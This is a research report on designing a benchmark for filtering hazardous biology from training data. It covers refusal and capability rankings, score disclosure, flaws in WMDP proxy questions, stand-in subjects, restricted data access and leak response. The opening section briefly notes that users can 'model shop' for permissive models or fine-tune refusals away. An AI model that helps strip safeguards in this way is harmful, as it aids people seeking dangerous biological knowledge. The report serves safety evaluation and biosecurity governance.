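Ranking models by how often they refuse gives little extra help to someone seeking harmful answers. Marshall and colleagues warn of "model shopping", in which someone takes each question to whichever model will answer it. But in their tests, the most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and combining six models only raised this to 388. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts. Someone who picked an open-weight model at random would therefore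 get most of the ranking's benefit, and could remove the remaining refusals by fine-tuning.

A ranking of models by capability is more informative than one by refusals, since fine-tuning a model to stop refusing doesn't teach it any biology. Wallace and colleagues published a capability ranking in 2025, reporting that gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's o3 across four SecureBio tests and better than a leading open-weight model from DeepSeek. Readers can predict most of the order in such a ranking from general benchmarks, so the hazard is greatest when a model does much better on the dangerous subject than its general ability would suggest.

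Scores for the benchmark's own entries carry very little of this risk. If the organiser copies DCLM's scales, the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and anyone looking for help with biology can download a far more capable model. The risk needs serious consideration only if the organiser also tests well-known open-weight models for comparison.

BioTIER (Marshall and colleagues) names all 52 models but disguises one topic, on which most of the models answered every time. The Biothreat benchmark (Ackerman and colleagues) names its nine categories of prompt and reports results for each, but doesn't identify the model, which was openly available and refused only 8.1% of the prompts. Readers therefore learn either which model is weak or where the weakness is, but not both. Withholding one of the two is a sensible rule for a filtering benchmark too, although hiding a topic won't work for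 long if people can find it by questioning public models.

Industry guidance falls between the two. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises evaluators to publish their main findings and which models they tested, but to share full threat models only within trusted networks and to keep specific vulnerabilities private. It advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but allows evaluators to name a model that is already public, because outside experts can then work on the problem. That reason is weaker for open-weight models, since nobody can fix the copies people have downloaded, although companies that host the model can still add safeguards and its developer can improve the next model.

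The forum also suggests disclosing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. An organiser could treat names the same way, by telling the developer privately and publishing the result later. By then, newer open-weight models would probably have made the weak one less attractive to an attacker, and the public would still learn that its developer had released it in that state.

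### Exact scores, bands, and pass or fail

Organisers can also publish scores in less detail. SecureBio publishes exact scores, and its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Exact scores let other researchers compare filters and calculate uncertainties. They also make it easier to extract information about the test through repeated submissions, a risk to address in the design of the scoring service.

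Reporting scores in bands hides small differences. This helps avoid singling out the most capable model, but filtering research often needs to measure those differences. With five-point bands, the scores of 33.7% and 30.8% in Anthropic's filtering study would both have been reported as "30% to 35%", and the filter would have appeared to have no effect.

Reporting scores in bands instead of as exact figures loses less information when the test is short. At launch, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) had 101 questions without images, the only ones that a text-only model can attempt. A score of 30% on 101 questions has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so reporting it to a decimal place adds almost no information.

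Results near the edge of a band depend heavily on where the organiser sets the cutoff. Ackerman and colleagues convert the share of worrying responses into letter grades. At the stricter of their two thresholds, 10.1% of responses exceeded the limit on the combined risk score, and the model got an A. But the paper's conversion table ends the A band at 9.99% for that threshold, which would make the grade a B. The table's column headings may be swapped.

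Reporting only pass or fail reveals the least and works for deciding whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. If BioTIER used the same limit, two of its 52 models would have passed when first tested. Models that refused 94.9% and 5.6% of the dangerous prompts would both have failed. A filtering benchmark that reported only pass or fail couldn't show whether the field was making progress.

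Publishing exact scores with margins of error is therefore best for the benchmark's own small models. Reporting scores in bands is a reasonable precaution for any capable open-weight model the organiser tests alongside them.

### What secrecy costs

Private tests contain mistakes just as public ones do, but fewer people can find them. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key, and nobody without access to the test can judge which answers are right. The test has also changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its size as 279 questions, 107 of them without images, and anyone comparing a 2026 score with one from 2025 would need to know which questions are different.

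The Biothreat results contain a clearer error. At the stricter threshold, Ackerman and colleagues report that 47.6% of all responses were either unsafe or both accurate and complete, which earns a C. On the same measure, they report between 75.9% and 94.4% for each of the nine categories, which earns an F in all of them. An overall percentage can't be lower than every one of its parts. The category figures are close to those for accuracy alone, so they may include answers that were accurate but incomplete. Readers can't correct the error without the ratings.

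Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a developer's conclusions are justified. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests that led Anthropic to add protections to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's published threshold was five times that score. Taken literally, that would be 125%, and Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. Epoch AI accepts some of this secrecy as valid but considers information hazards "unlikely to be the full story", because developers also leave out harmless details. It still thinks Anthropic was largely right to take the precaution.

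Access rules based on reputation also exclude newcomers. Marshall and colleagues offer their data to organisations with "a track record in AI safety research", which a new university group or a small developer may not have. Such a group can't easily build a track record in testing filters if it needs one to get the tests. Most of these groups couldn't realistically hire fifteen experts to grade long answers instead.

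The test makers have answers to some of these complaints. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developers', doesn't let developers redact unfavourable findings, and states whether its own redactions affect the conclusions. It shares one set of questions with companies and never shares another, then compares models' scores on the two to catch models that have seen the shared set. It doesn't give companies the solutions to the shared questions, reports only summary statistics so that nobody can train towards particular tasks, and publishes corrections when it finds errors. Ackerman and colleagues reply that a test without published answers is harder to train on, and they provide a guide for others who want to run it.

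These protections work well against cheating by the companies under test but less well against mistakes by the test makers, who can correct only the errors they notice.

Researchers would find some of those mistakes if test makers published more of the data that accompanies the questions. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models disclose dangerous biomedical details, redacts sensitive prompts and responses but keeps each record's identifier, labels and outcome so other researchers can reproduce the statistics. If Ackerman and colleagues had released each prompt's category and ratings without its text, any reader could have recalculated the grades.

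The forum's guidance offers another reason to be open about a filtering benchmark's methods. It reports that some experts want more transparency when an evaluator concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is the conclusion a successful filter is supposed to support. A low score might also mean that the questions were faulty or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Finding faulty questions requires reading them, so the organiser should let a few outside experts check a random sample in confidence and should publish how many they reject. If the experts check 50 questions and find no faults, the share of faulty questions in the whole test is unlikely to exceed about 6%.

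## Building the benchmark on proxy knowledge

An organiser could drop most of these restrictions by testing filters on knowledge that is safe to publish. The best-known attempt at such a test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which supplied the biology questions for *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filtering study. Much of the public evidence that filtering works is a fall in WMDP scores, so it matters a lot how closely those scores track the real hazard.

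### How the WMDP team wrote and reviewed its questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels. The least dangerous is general science, which is harmless and which a model should keep. The most dangerous is knowledge that would directly help with an attack, which the team didn't want to publish even as questions. WMDP tests the level in between, in the hope that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the most dangerous kind.

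The team began with a threat model for each subject, which described the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. The stages run from choosing an agent to releasing it in biology, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in for computer security, and from buying materials to using the weapon in chemistry. Experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages, but they approached the most dangerous parts indirectly.

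Some questions cover precursors, the knowledge a person would normally need first. The team's example is published research on making known pathogens more dangerous, which comes before developing new ones. Other questions cover neighbours, which belong to a sensitive topic but stop just short of the sensitive material. The team used these in chemistry, where questions on a single topic range from harmless to very dangerous. A third group covers components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon. The team asked about the parts that are mostly useful to attackers, so that removing the knowledge would hurt defenders less.

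At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate review for danger, subject experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team immediately dropped it. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls on weapons and dual-use technology.

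This left 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in computer security and 408 in chemistry. They cost more than $200,000, or about $55 each. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives the original number as 4,157, so scores from the first release aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

The team acknowledged that the finished set might still serve as a roadmap for malicious use. The set's published breakdown reveals some of the experts' priorities. Only 20 of the security questions cover gathering information on a target, while 1,242 cover finding software flaws and preparing to exploit them, which the team considers the hardest stage in many attacks.

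### The document collections, and why chemistry has none

Li and colleagues also collected documents for researchers who want to remove the knowledge as well as measure it. The biology collection is the 24,453 papers that EleutherAI's researchers later used to build their filter. The security collection comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team searched the site by keyword, had an open-weight model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those rated 9 or 10. Anyone can download the questions, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that researchers have to register to get the biology papers.

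The team measured models' chemistry knowledge but didn't try to remove it, because they were unsure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the damage to general ability. They considered biology the best candidate for removal. A model can lose the history of weapons programmes with little harm to vaccine research, whereas most security knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. An organiser who wants a chemistry track would have to collect the documents and argue that removing them is worthwhile.

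The team used the biology papers to write the questions, so a filter built from those papers learns to recognise the kind of document that answers the test. It could do very well on WMDP while missing equally dangerous documents on subjects the questions don't cover. This may have made the filters in *Deep Ignorance* look more effective than they were, and it would do the same for any competition entry built that way.

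### What 122 withheld questions can show

Li and colleagues had one direct way to check their proxy, a private test of 122 biology questions that they had removed during the review as too sensitive to publish. They applied RMU, their own unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. RMU does this by training the model so that hazardous text produces large, meaningless internal activity, while its activity on ordinary text stays much the same.

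The model's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. The team reports the private results only in a chart, where they are similar to the public scores before and after unlearning. It concludes that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety makes a stronger claim in its announcement, that unlearning the public material "successfully removes" the private knowledge as well.

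With so few questions, the private score is imprecise. The standard error of a score near 30% on 122 questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 122) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. If the private score after unlearning was also 31%, the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 39%. On the public questions, RMU removed 84% of the model's accuracy above chance. At 39%, it would have removed only about 63% of it on the private ones. The experiment therefore shows that much of the private knowledge went, but can't show that it fell as far as the public knowledge did.

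A larger problem for a filtering benchmark is that the team tested unlearning rather than filtering. RMU badly damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. A method that removes most of a field will probably remove the sensitive part too. A good filter is more selective, so there is less reason to expect the same result.

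The argument about precursors is also weaker for filtering than for unlearning. The team reasoned that unlearning a precursor would unlearn much of what builds on it. But a filter that removes documents about the precursor leaves documents about more advanced methods in the pool unless it recognises those too. A language model can memorise a description of an advanced method without the basics a student would usually need to follow it.

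The same team also wrote the private and public questions in the same format, so any weakness in how it wrote questions would affect both. The comparison used one model, measured twice, and almost any two biology tests would give similar results for a model before and after someone had disrupted its knowledge of biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that lower WMDP scores don't show that hazardous capabilities are completely or robustly gone. It adds that tests in this area often lack construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are meant to.

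### Flaws in the questions

*Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The paper's unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the same questions, less than 7 points higher.

To find the worst questions, they showed three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest score came from a model with a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. The table shows how their main models scored on each part. (EleutherAI's own page gives slightly different figures for the robust subset.)

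| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The strong filter does better on the full test, but on the robust subset the weak filter leads by less than a point. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the two filters are best considered tied. In a competition scored on the full test, the strong filter would have won largely because of items that models can answer without reading the question.

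The researchers also made a completion-style version, in which the options never appear together. A program gives the model the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates the probability the model assigns to the words of that answer, corrected for length. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers removed 197 questions, leaving 1,076.

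A filtered model might score lower on both versions because it is worse at taking exams, not because it knows less. To check this, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing the ones their blocklist caught. The models improved by about the same amount on the robust subset (2.0 and 2.1 points), so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the gap between them.

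A model does much worse when it has to write its own answer than when it chooses from a list. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, scored 79.2% on WMDP's biology questions with the options and 42.7% without them. After they applied RMU, it answered only 8.4% correctly without the options, but at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail in 13.8% of its responses. That share was 38.7% on the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered actionable. A wrong answer can still contain a useful procedure or quantity, which an organiser who counts only correct answers would miss.

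### Whether WMDP still separates models

The clearest recent scores are for open-weight models. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four of them scored 78–86% on biology, 65–77% on chemistry, and 61–71% on security. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 64.7% on chemistry, and 55.3% on security. GPT-4 dates from 2023, yet its biology score is in the middle of the newer models' range, so the biology test seems close to its practical ceiling. It probably can't distinguish between the strongest models of 2026, which is one reason evaluators have moved to harder expert tests.

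Developers still use parts of WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes the benchmark's chemistry questions among the evidence for releasing an open-weight model in November 2026, but cautions that the scores don't establish operational capability.

Meta's results also allow a rough comparison between the security questions and practical hacking. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or solve a similar puzzle. The last column gives the average share of steps completed on ten practice machines, and no model fully broke into any of them.

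| Model | WMDP security questions | Cybench challenges solved | Steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

The models' ranking on the WMDP questions is almost the exact reverse of their ranking on Cybench, but it nearly matches their ranking on the practice machines. Four models are too few to establish whether the questions predict hacking ability, and Meta suspects that gpt-oss sometimes described a solution without carrying it out, perhaps because of its safety training. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that a model that knows less about hacking, as measured by WMDP, is also worse at it.

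The ceiling matters less for a filtering benchmark than for a developer testing its latest model, because the models used to test filters are small. EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter models scored well below it. Much smaller models score too low to be useful, because if a model is already guessing on every question without filtering, comparing its score with a filtered model's can't show whether the filter removed anything.

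### The closer the proxy, the greater the hazard

A proxy that shares facts, sources and vocabulary with the real hazard is a good measure, because a filter that removes one will probably remove most of the other. But its labels, classifier and questions would also be more useful to an attacker. A more distant proxy is safer to publish but measures the removal of hazardous knowledge less well. WMDP is a compromise, and people can reasonably criticise it as either too close to the hazard or too far from it. If the judges that Lee and colleagues used are right, relatively few of its biology answers are actionable. This makes publishing the questions less worrying, but it also means that a low score mostly shows that a model lacks knowledge that wasn't very dangerous.

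Some developers write tests that are closer to the hazardous knowledge and keep them private. Meta, for example, runs WMDP alongside its own private tests, which use less harmful agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is enough if a company only needs to convince itself, but outsiders can't use the tests to compare filters.

The dilemma is less severe for filtering than for measuring what a finished model can do. How hard a subject is to filter depends on how rare its documents are, how much vocabulary they share with harmless subjects, how many of them repeat each fact, and how much a model can infer from the text left after filtering. It depends little on how dangerous the subject is. An organiser can therefore look for a harmless subject that resembles the hazardous one in these ways without bringing the benchmark any closer to the dangerous facts.

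### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford took this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, posted in January 2026. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving knowledge of biology, much as a safety filter would try to remove weapons-related biology and keep the rest. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. In early experiments, even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on an ordinary web crawl, so they switched to a selection of more educational pages.

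The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Most were too small for medical exams, so Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted the text of medical papers compared with biology papers and unrelated ones. This measure works at sizes where multiple-choice scores are noise, which makes it useful for a benchmark with small-scale tracks that need little compute. Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models two medical exams and a set of health questions that people commonly search for.

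Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical tokens left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Filtered models scored near chance on the two exams. On free-response questions, models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and document filtering again had less effect. A competition that accepts only lists of documents, as DCLM's filtering track does, would exclude token filtering, the more effective method.

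The great advantage of a stand-in like medicine is that the organiser can publish everything, including the labels, removed sets, classifiers, and questions with their answers. Outsiders could then check every part of the comparison without applying for access.

But medical documents are common on the web, while documents containing hazardous weapons knowledge are rare, and this difference affects measured precision. In the earlier example of a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, less than 1% of the flagged documents were hazardous. If 5% of the pool were medical, an equally accurate medical classifier would flag a set that was 83% medical. A filter could therefore look precise on medicine and still delete a hundred harmless documents for each hazardous one. An organiser can avoid this by choosing a narrow proxy topic within a large, similar subject, such as a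 rare branch of veterinary medicine.

Results for one subject may not hold for another. Li and colleagues tried RMU, an unlearning method, on the same model for economics, law and physics. It reduced accuracy on the chosen economics questions from 60.2% to 27.3%, while accuracy in econometrics, a neighbouring subject they wanted to keep, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. In law, accuracy on the target questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy in jurisprudence, which they also wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The damage filtering does to neighbouring subjects may vary in the same way, and an organiser who used only one stand-in wouldn't find out.

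Resistance to retraining may also vary by subject. In the medical experiments, restoring the largest model's knowledge took only about 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after token removal. *Deep Ignorance* reports that document filtering outperformed earlier methods by a factor of more than ten. The studies used different models and compared filtering with different unlearning methods, so the subject may not explain the difference. Testing several subjects on a shared benchmark could show whether it does.

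### Inventing facts and planting them

The organiser could make up a subject instead of choosing a real one. It would write several hundred facts about, say, the properties of imaginary minerals, put them into articles, forum posts and exam answers, and mix these into the text pool. Teams would get some examples and have to filter out the rest. Each model would then answer questions about the minerals.

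This gives the organiser something no real subject can offer, a complete record of where each fact appears. It can count a filter's misses exactly, without experts, and knows that a model trained from scratch has no other source for the facts. It can also control how often they appear, which is important because repetition makes filtering much harder. If a filter catches each document with probability r, independently, the chance that it removes all k copies of a fact is

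rᵏ

If a filter catches 98% of documents, and catches each one independently, its chance of removing every copy of a fact is 98% for a fact that appears once, 72% for one that appears 16 times, and 0.6% for one that appears 256 times. Whether the surviving copies are enough for a model to learn the fact depends on the model's size. An organiser could measure this by planting 100 facts at each of five frequencies (1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies), which takes 34,100 documents, or 0.03% of a pool of 100 million.

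No study described here has run such a competition. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, where false biology seemed to help models guess the answers to real questions. Imaginary minerals should avoid this problem because they have no real counterpart, but models could still guess the answers if the wrong options sounded out of place.

Planted text also has weaknesses. An entry could win by recognising the style of the model that wrote the planted text, so the organiser should use several models and human writers. A harder problem is that invented facts aren't surrounded by a field of related knowledge. In real biology, a model might infer a missing fact from related ones, and a filter might wrongly delete harmless material that resembles the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford complain more generally that existing tests for removing capabilities either need large models or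 measure only knowledge, and planted facts measure knowledge in its simplest form. They are best for counting how much gets past a filter, and can't replace a real subject.

### A small private check on the real hazard

None of these substitutes directly shows that a filter removes the real hazard. To test that, the organiser has to work with some dangerous material, but it can keep the amount small and publish none of it.

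WMDP's private set suggests how many questions this would take. On the robust subset, filtering reduced scores from about 43% to 34%. With 122 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the two scores are independent, so the 9-point fall could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of this size reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) would take around 450 questions. These would cost about $25,000 at WMDP's average, though experts on the real hazard may well charge more. Comparing the two models' answers question by question should reduce the number needed somewhat.

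The questions should test factual knowledge, because a small model will fail an expert troubleshooting test whether or not anyone filtered its pretraining data. If the unfiltered model scores near chance on the private questions, the organiser can't learn from the check whether the filter worked and shouldn't report the result as a success.

The WMDP team could run a version of this experiment with little extra work. It has 122 sensitive questions that it keeps private, and EleutherAI has published models trained with several filters and one trained without any. Scoring those models on the private questions would be the first direct test of whether filtering with WMDP's papers also removes the more hazardous knowledge. The set is too small to rank the filters, but it could show whether they failed completely.

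### Validating a proxy before the competition

An organiser can do most of the validation in public, and should do it before teams start designing filters around the proxy.

1. Write down the claim the proxy has to support. "Filters that do better on the proxy also remove more of the real hazard" is enough to rank entries. "A model with a low score is safe" is a much stronger claim, and none of the evidence on WMDP supports it. Decide now what result would make you abandon the proxy.

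2. Look for shortcuts. Score the longest-answer rule and a few models that see only the options, then remove the questions they get right too easily. Compare the filters on the multiple-choice and completion-style versions, and treat them as tied if the order changes.

3. Train an unfiltered model at every scale in the competition. Drop the questions at any scale where it scores close to chance, and measure how well the models predict text on the subject instead.

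4. Test the filters on topics they weren't built for. WMDP's biology questions cover six topics, so a researcher could build a filter from papers on four of them and score it on the other two. If it works only on the first four, there is little reason to expect it to catch more hazardous material that nobody showed it.

5. Have experts collect a few hundred truly hazardous documents in private, and measure what share of them each filter catches. This needs no training runs. A filter that catches 98% of proxy documents and 60% of these (invented figures) has learned the proxy too narrowly.

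6. Train models with about ten different filters, including one that deletes documents at random and one that deletes the whole subject. Score them on the proxy and on the private questions, then compare the two rankings. With ten filters, the rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Calculate it again without the two extreme filters, since almost any proxy can tell those apart.

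The last step is the most expensive. At DCLM's largest scale, ten models would take about 73,000 H100-hours, or $292,000 at $4 an hour. The organiser could use a smaller scale, provided that the unfiltered model still knows enough to answer the private questions. If that is still too expensive, the organiser can run only the first five steps and describe the results as a comparison of filters on the proxy, without claiming anything about weapons.

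## Running a restricted-access track

Some research on filters can't rely on a proxy. For example, a team that wants to know why its filter misses certain hazardous documents has to read them. A restricted-access track gives such materials to vetted participants under agreed conditions, as holders of human genetic data have done for years. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, published an investigation after people offered its data for sale online. The investigation (UK Biobank, 2026) shows in detail how such an arrangement can fail.

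### Sorting the materials into tiers

The organiser's first job is to decide how much protection each item needs. For pathogen data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical data | Condition for access | Main added safeguards |
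|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access | Logs, rate limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as virulence, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use | Secure workspace, decoy records |
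| BDL-4 | Data on enhanced variants of potential pandemic viruses | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, monitoring across institutions |

The levels are only a proposal. They are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements teach a model more about dangerous traits than sequences do, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal published in *Science*, asks governments to keep the restrictions narrow and reassess them regularly.

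The scheme covers biological measurements and doesn't mention text, so taken literally it would put a benchmark's labels in BDL-0. But Bloomfield and colleagues designed it for newly created data, and an expert's labels are new even when the documents are old. An organiser can therefore apply the same principle by assigning each item to a tier according to how much work it would save an attacker.

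Vetting can also depend on the form of access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools into four risk levels and requires less vetting to use a hosted copy than to download one. At the third level, someone who wants to download the tool must prove their identity and give a reason, while a user of the hosted copy only has to be identifiable and legitimate.

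A filtering benchmark probably needs only three access tiers. The first is public. Vetted teams can download the second, which could hold labels on proxy documents. Participants can use the third only in a secure workspace, and it could hold expert labels on more hazardous documents. Anything that would let someone rebuild an item from a higher tier belongs in that tier, so a precise classifier trained on the workspace labels has to stay there.

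### Vetting people and institutions

Existing access controls range from a web form to a background check. According to Carter and Butchello, the model-hosting site Hugging Face lets developers require users to register and accept a licence, and the influenza database GISAID requires an institutional email address. Microsoft and the biosecurity group IBBIS set up tiered access to material from a study of weaknesses in DNA-synthesis screening, and a filtering benchmark would contain similar material. A small organisation with similar data told Carter and Butchello that it expected to need staff time to vet each user and money for lawyers.

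Their framework adds checks as the risk rises. The lowest level requires an automated check of an email address or phone number, plus evidence of an affiliation. The next adds a video call or government identification, and evidence, such as publications, that the person belongs to the scientific community. At the highest level, the host also examines the project's funding or oversight documents and may contact a colleague who knows about the project. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar three-tier scheme modelled on the customer checks that banks use against money laundering.

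For a filtering benchmark, the most useful question to ask applicants is probably why their project can't use the proxy. Many won't have a good answer, and they can join the public track without anyone having to judge their character.

The organiser should vet everyone who will handle the data and give each person a separate account. UK Biobank requires institutions to have a track record in health research, checks each researcher's background, and screens names against sanctions lists. Even so, in two of the three cases it investigated most closely, the hospital involved said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account.

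### The data use agreement

The institution should sign the agreement, since it has more to lose than a student who will leave in a year. UK Biobank uses a non-negotiable contract that usually lasts three years. It limits use of the data to the approved project, forbids sharing them and requires deletion at the end. Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature rather than a click for riskier tools, and say that the field still has no standard licence to use as a template.

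A filtering benchmark needs some access terms that a health database doesn't. Participants should agree not to release a set of removed documents or a classifier made with the labels, and not to paste the documents into outside AI services. They should also agree to show the organiser any paper before posting it, report a suspected leak within a day, and allow an audit. The organiser has few ways to enforce these terms abroad, and in practice the main penalty is losing access.

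### Download or secure workspace

Once a team has downloaded the data, the organiser depends on the team's security and honesty. The organiser can instead keep the data in a secure workspace, where the team runs its code and can take out only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues point to several health databases that already work this way, though none of them has hosted large AI training runs.

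UK Biobank had only partly adopted this model. It began letting researchers download data in 2012, opened an online platform to all of them in 2021, and made the platform the default in 2024. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people behind the three listings used this lack of checks to export altered data. Checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system for 2027.

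Checking exports would be even harder for a filtering benchmark because labels take up so little space. Suppose 20,000 documents in a public pool of 100 million are hazardous. Identifying one document takes about 27 bits, so the whole list fits in less than 70 kilobytes, small enough for a participant to hide in a chart. The safest rule is to export only short tables in a fixed format, such as error rates rounded to the nearest percent.

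The team's trained filter would also have to stay inside the workspace. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights trained on high-hazard data, and UK Biobank's investigators worry that people could prompt a model trained on its records to reproduce them. A list of the documents a filter keeps is no safer to export, because it reveals which ones were removed. The organiser therefore has to train the benchmark's language models inside the workspace or collect the filtered data directly. This makes the workspace similar to evaluation as a service, except that participants can still read the documents.

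### Marking copies, logging use and ending access

Marks in each copy help the organiser trace a leak. The organiser can't alter documents in a public pool, but can add decoys to the labels by marking a different set of harmless documents as hazardous for each team. If a team's list contains 20 decoys and someone leaks a random tenth of it, the leak has a 12% chance of containing no decoys. With 100 decoys, the chance falls to about 0.003%. Decoys are labelling errors that make filters worse, so the organiser should use as few as will work. Two teams can find the decoys by comparing their lists, and most of the decoys are lost if someone leaks a classifier trained on the list instead of the list itself.

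A mark shows which copy leaked, but it may not show who was responsible. UK Biobank used coded participant numbers to trace a screenshot in the second listing to one hospital's project. But the dataset it later examined had gone to a different project at another hospital, and UK Biobank still had no explanation for the mismatch when it published its report. An organiser should therefore suspend a team when its mark turns up in a leak, but investigate before accusing anyone.

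Logs should record who opened which documents, when and from where. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest alerts for patterns such as a large download in the week before someone leaves an institution. The alerts have to reach a person quickly. UK Biobank's platform provider flagged suspicious activity only after the event, and UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the sale listings, which the charity learned of from an anonymous email.

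Access should end on a fixed date. In a workspace, the organiser closes the account, but with downloads it has to trust the team to delete its copies. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm deletion after their contracts ended. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, a notice about reopening, makes access conditional on up-to-date training, reports and deletions. A competition can create a stronger incentive by withholding a team's official score until the team certifies deletion. Nobody can verify the certificate, though, because a copy on a private hard drive leaves no trace.

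### Responding to a leak

UK Biobank received the tip on Tuesday 14 April and had a team investigating within two hours. By Friday it had written to three institutions and notified the data protection regulator. The government heard on Monday and the full board on Tuesday, and the platform closed on Thursday 23 April. The last letters to participants went out on 7 May. The investigators concluded that the board and the participants should have heard sooner, and the board now expects to hear of an incident within 24 hours. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

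Closing the platform badly disrupted honest users' work. UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers and stopped their analyses partway through. It first expected to reopen in early May, then planned a phased return from September, initially without downloads of results. An organiser should be able to suspend one team without stopping the others, but that helps only if the other teams can't exploit the same weakness.

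A benchmark's plan for leaks should name a person who can suspend access at any hour, and a deputy. They need to obtain a sample of the leaked material, compare it with the marked copies, fix the weakness that allowed the leak and ask the hosting site to remove the file. Public statements should not describe the contents in a way that helps people look for them. The organiser should then assume that the file is permanently available, reconsider every item that would be more dangerous combined with it, and replace any leaked test material before the next round.

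### The chance of a leak

If each of n teams independently has a probability q of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, an illustrative value, the chance is about 10% for 10 teams and 39% for 50. The table compares some ways to lower that chance, also using invented probabilities.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 50 teams download everything | 39% |
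| 10 teams download everything | 10% |
| 50 teams use a workspace that cuts each team's risk to 0.2% | 10% |
| The same workspace, with a 2% chance that the host itself fails | 11% |
| 50 teams download one of five parts, ten teams to a part | 39% for some part, 10% for any given part |

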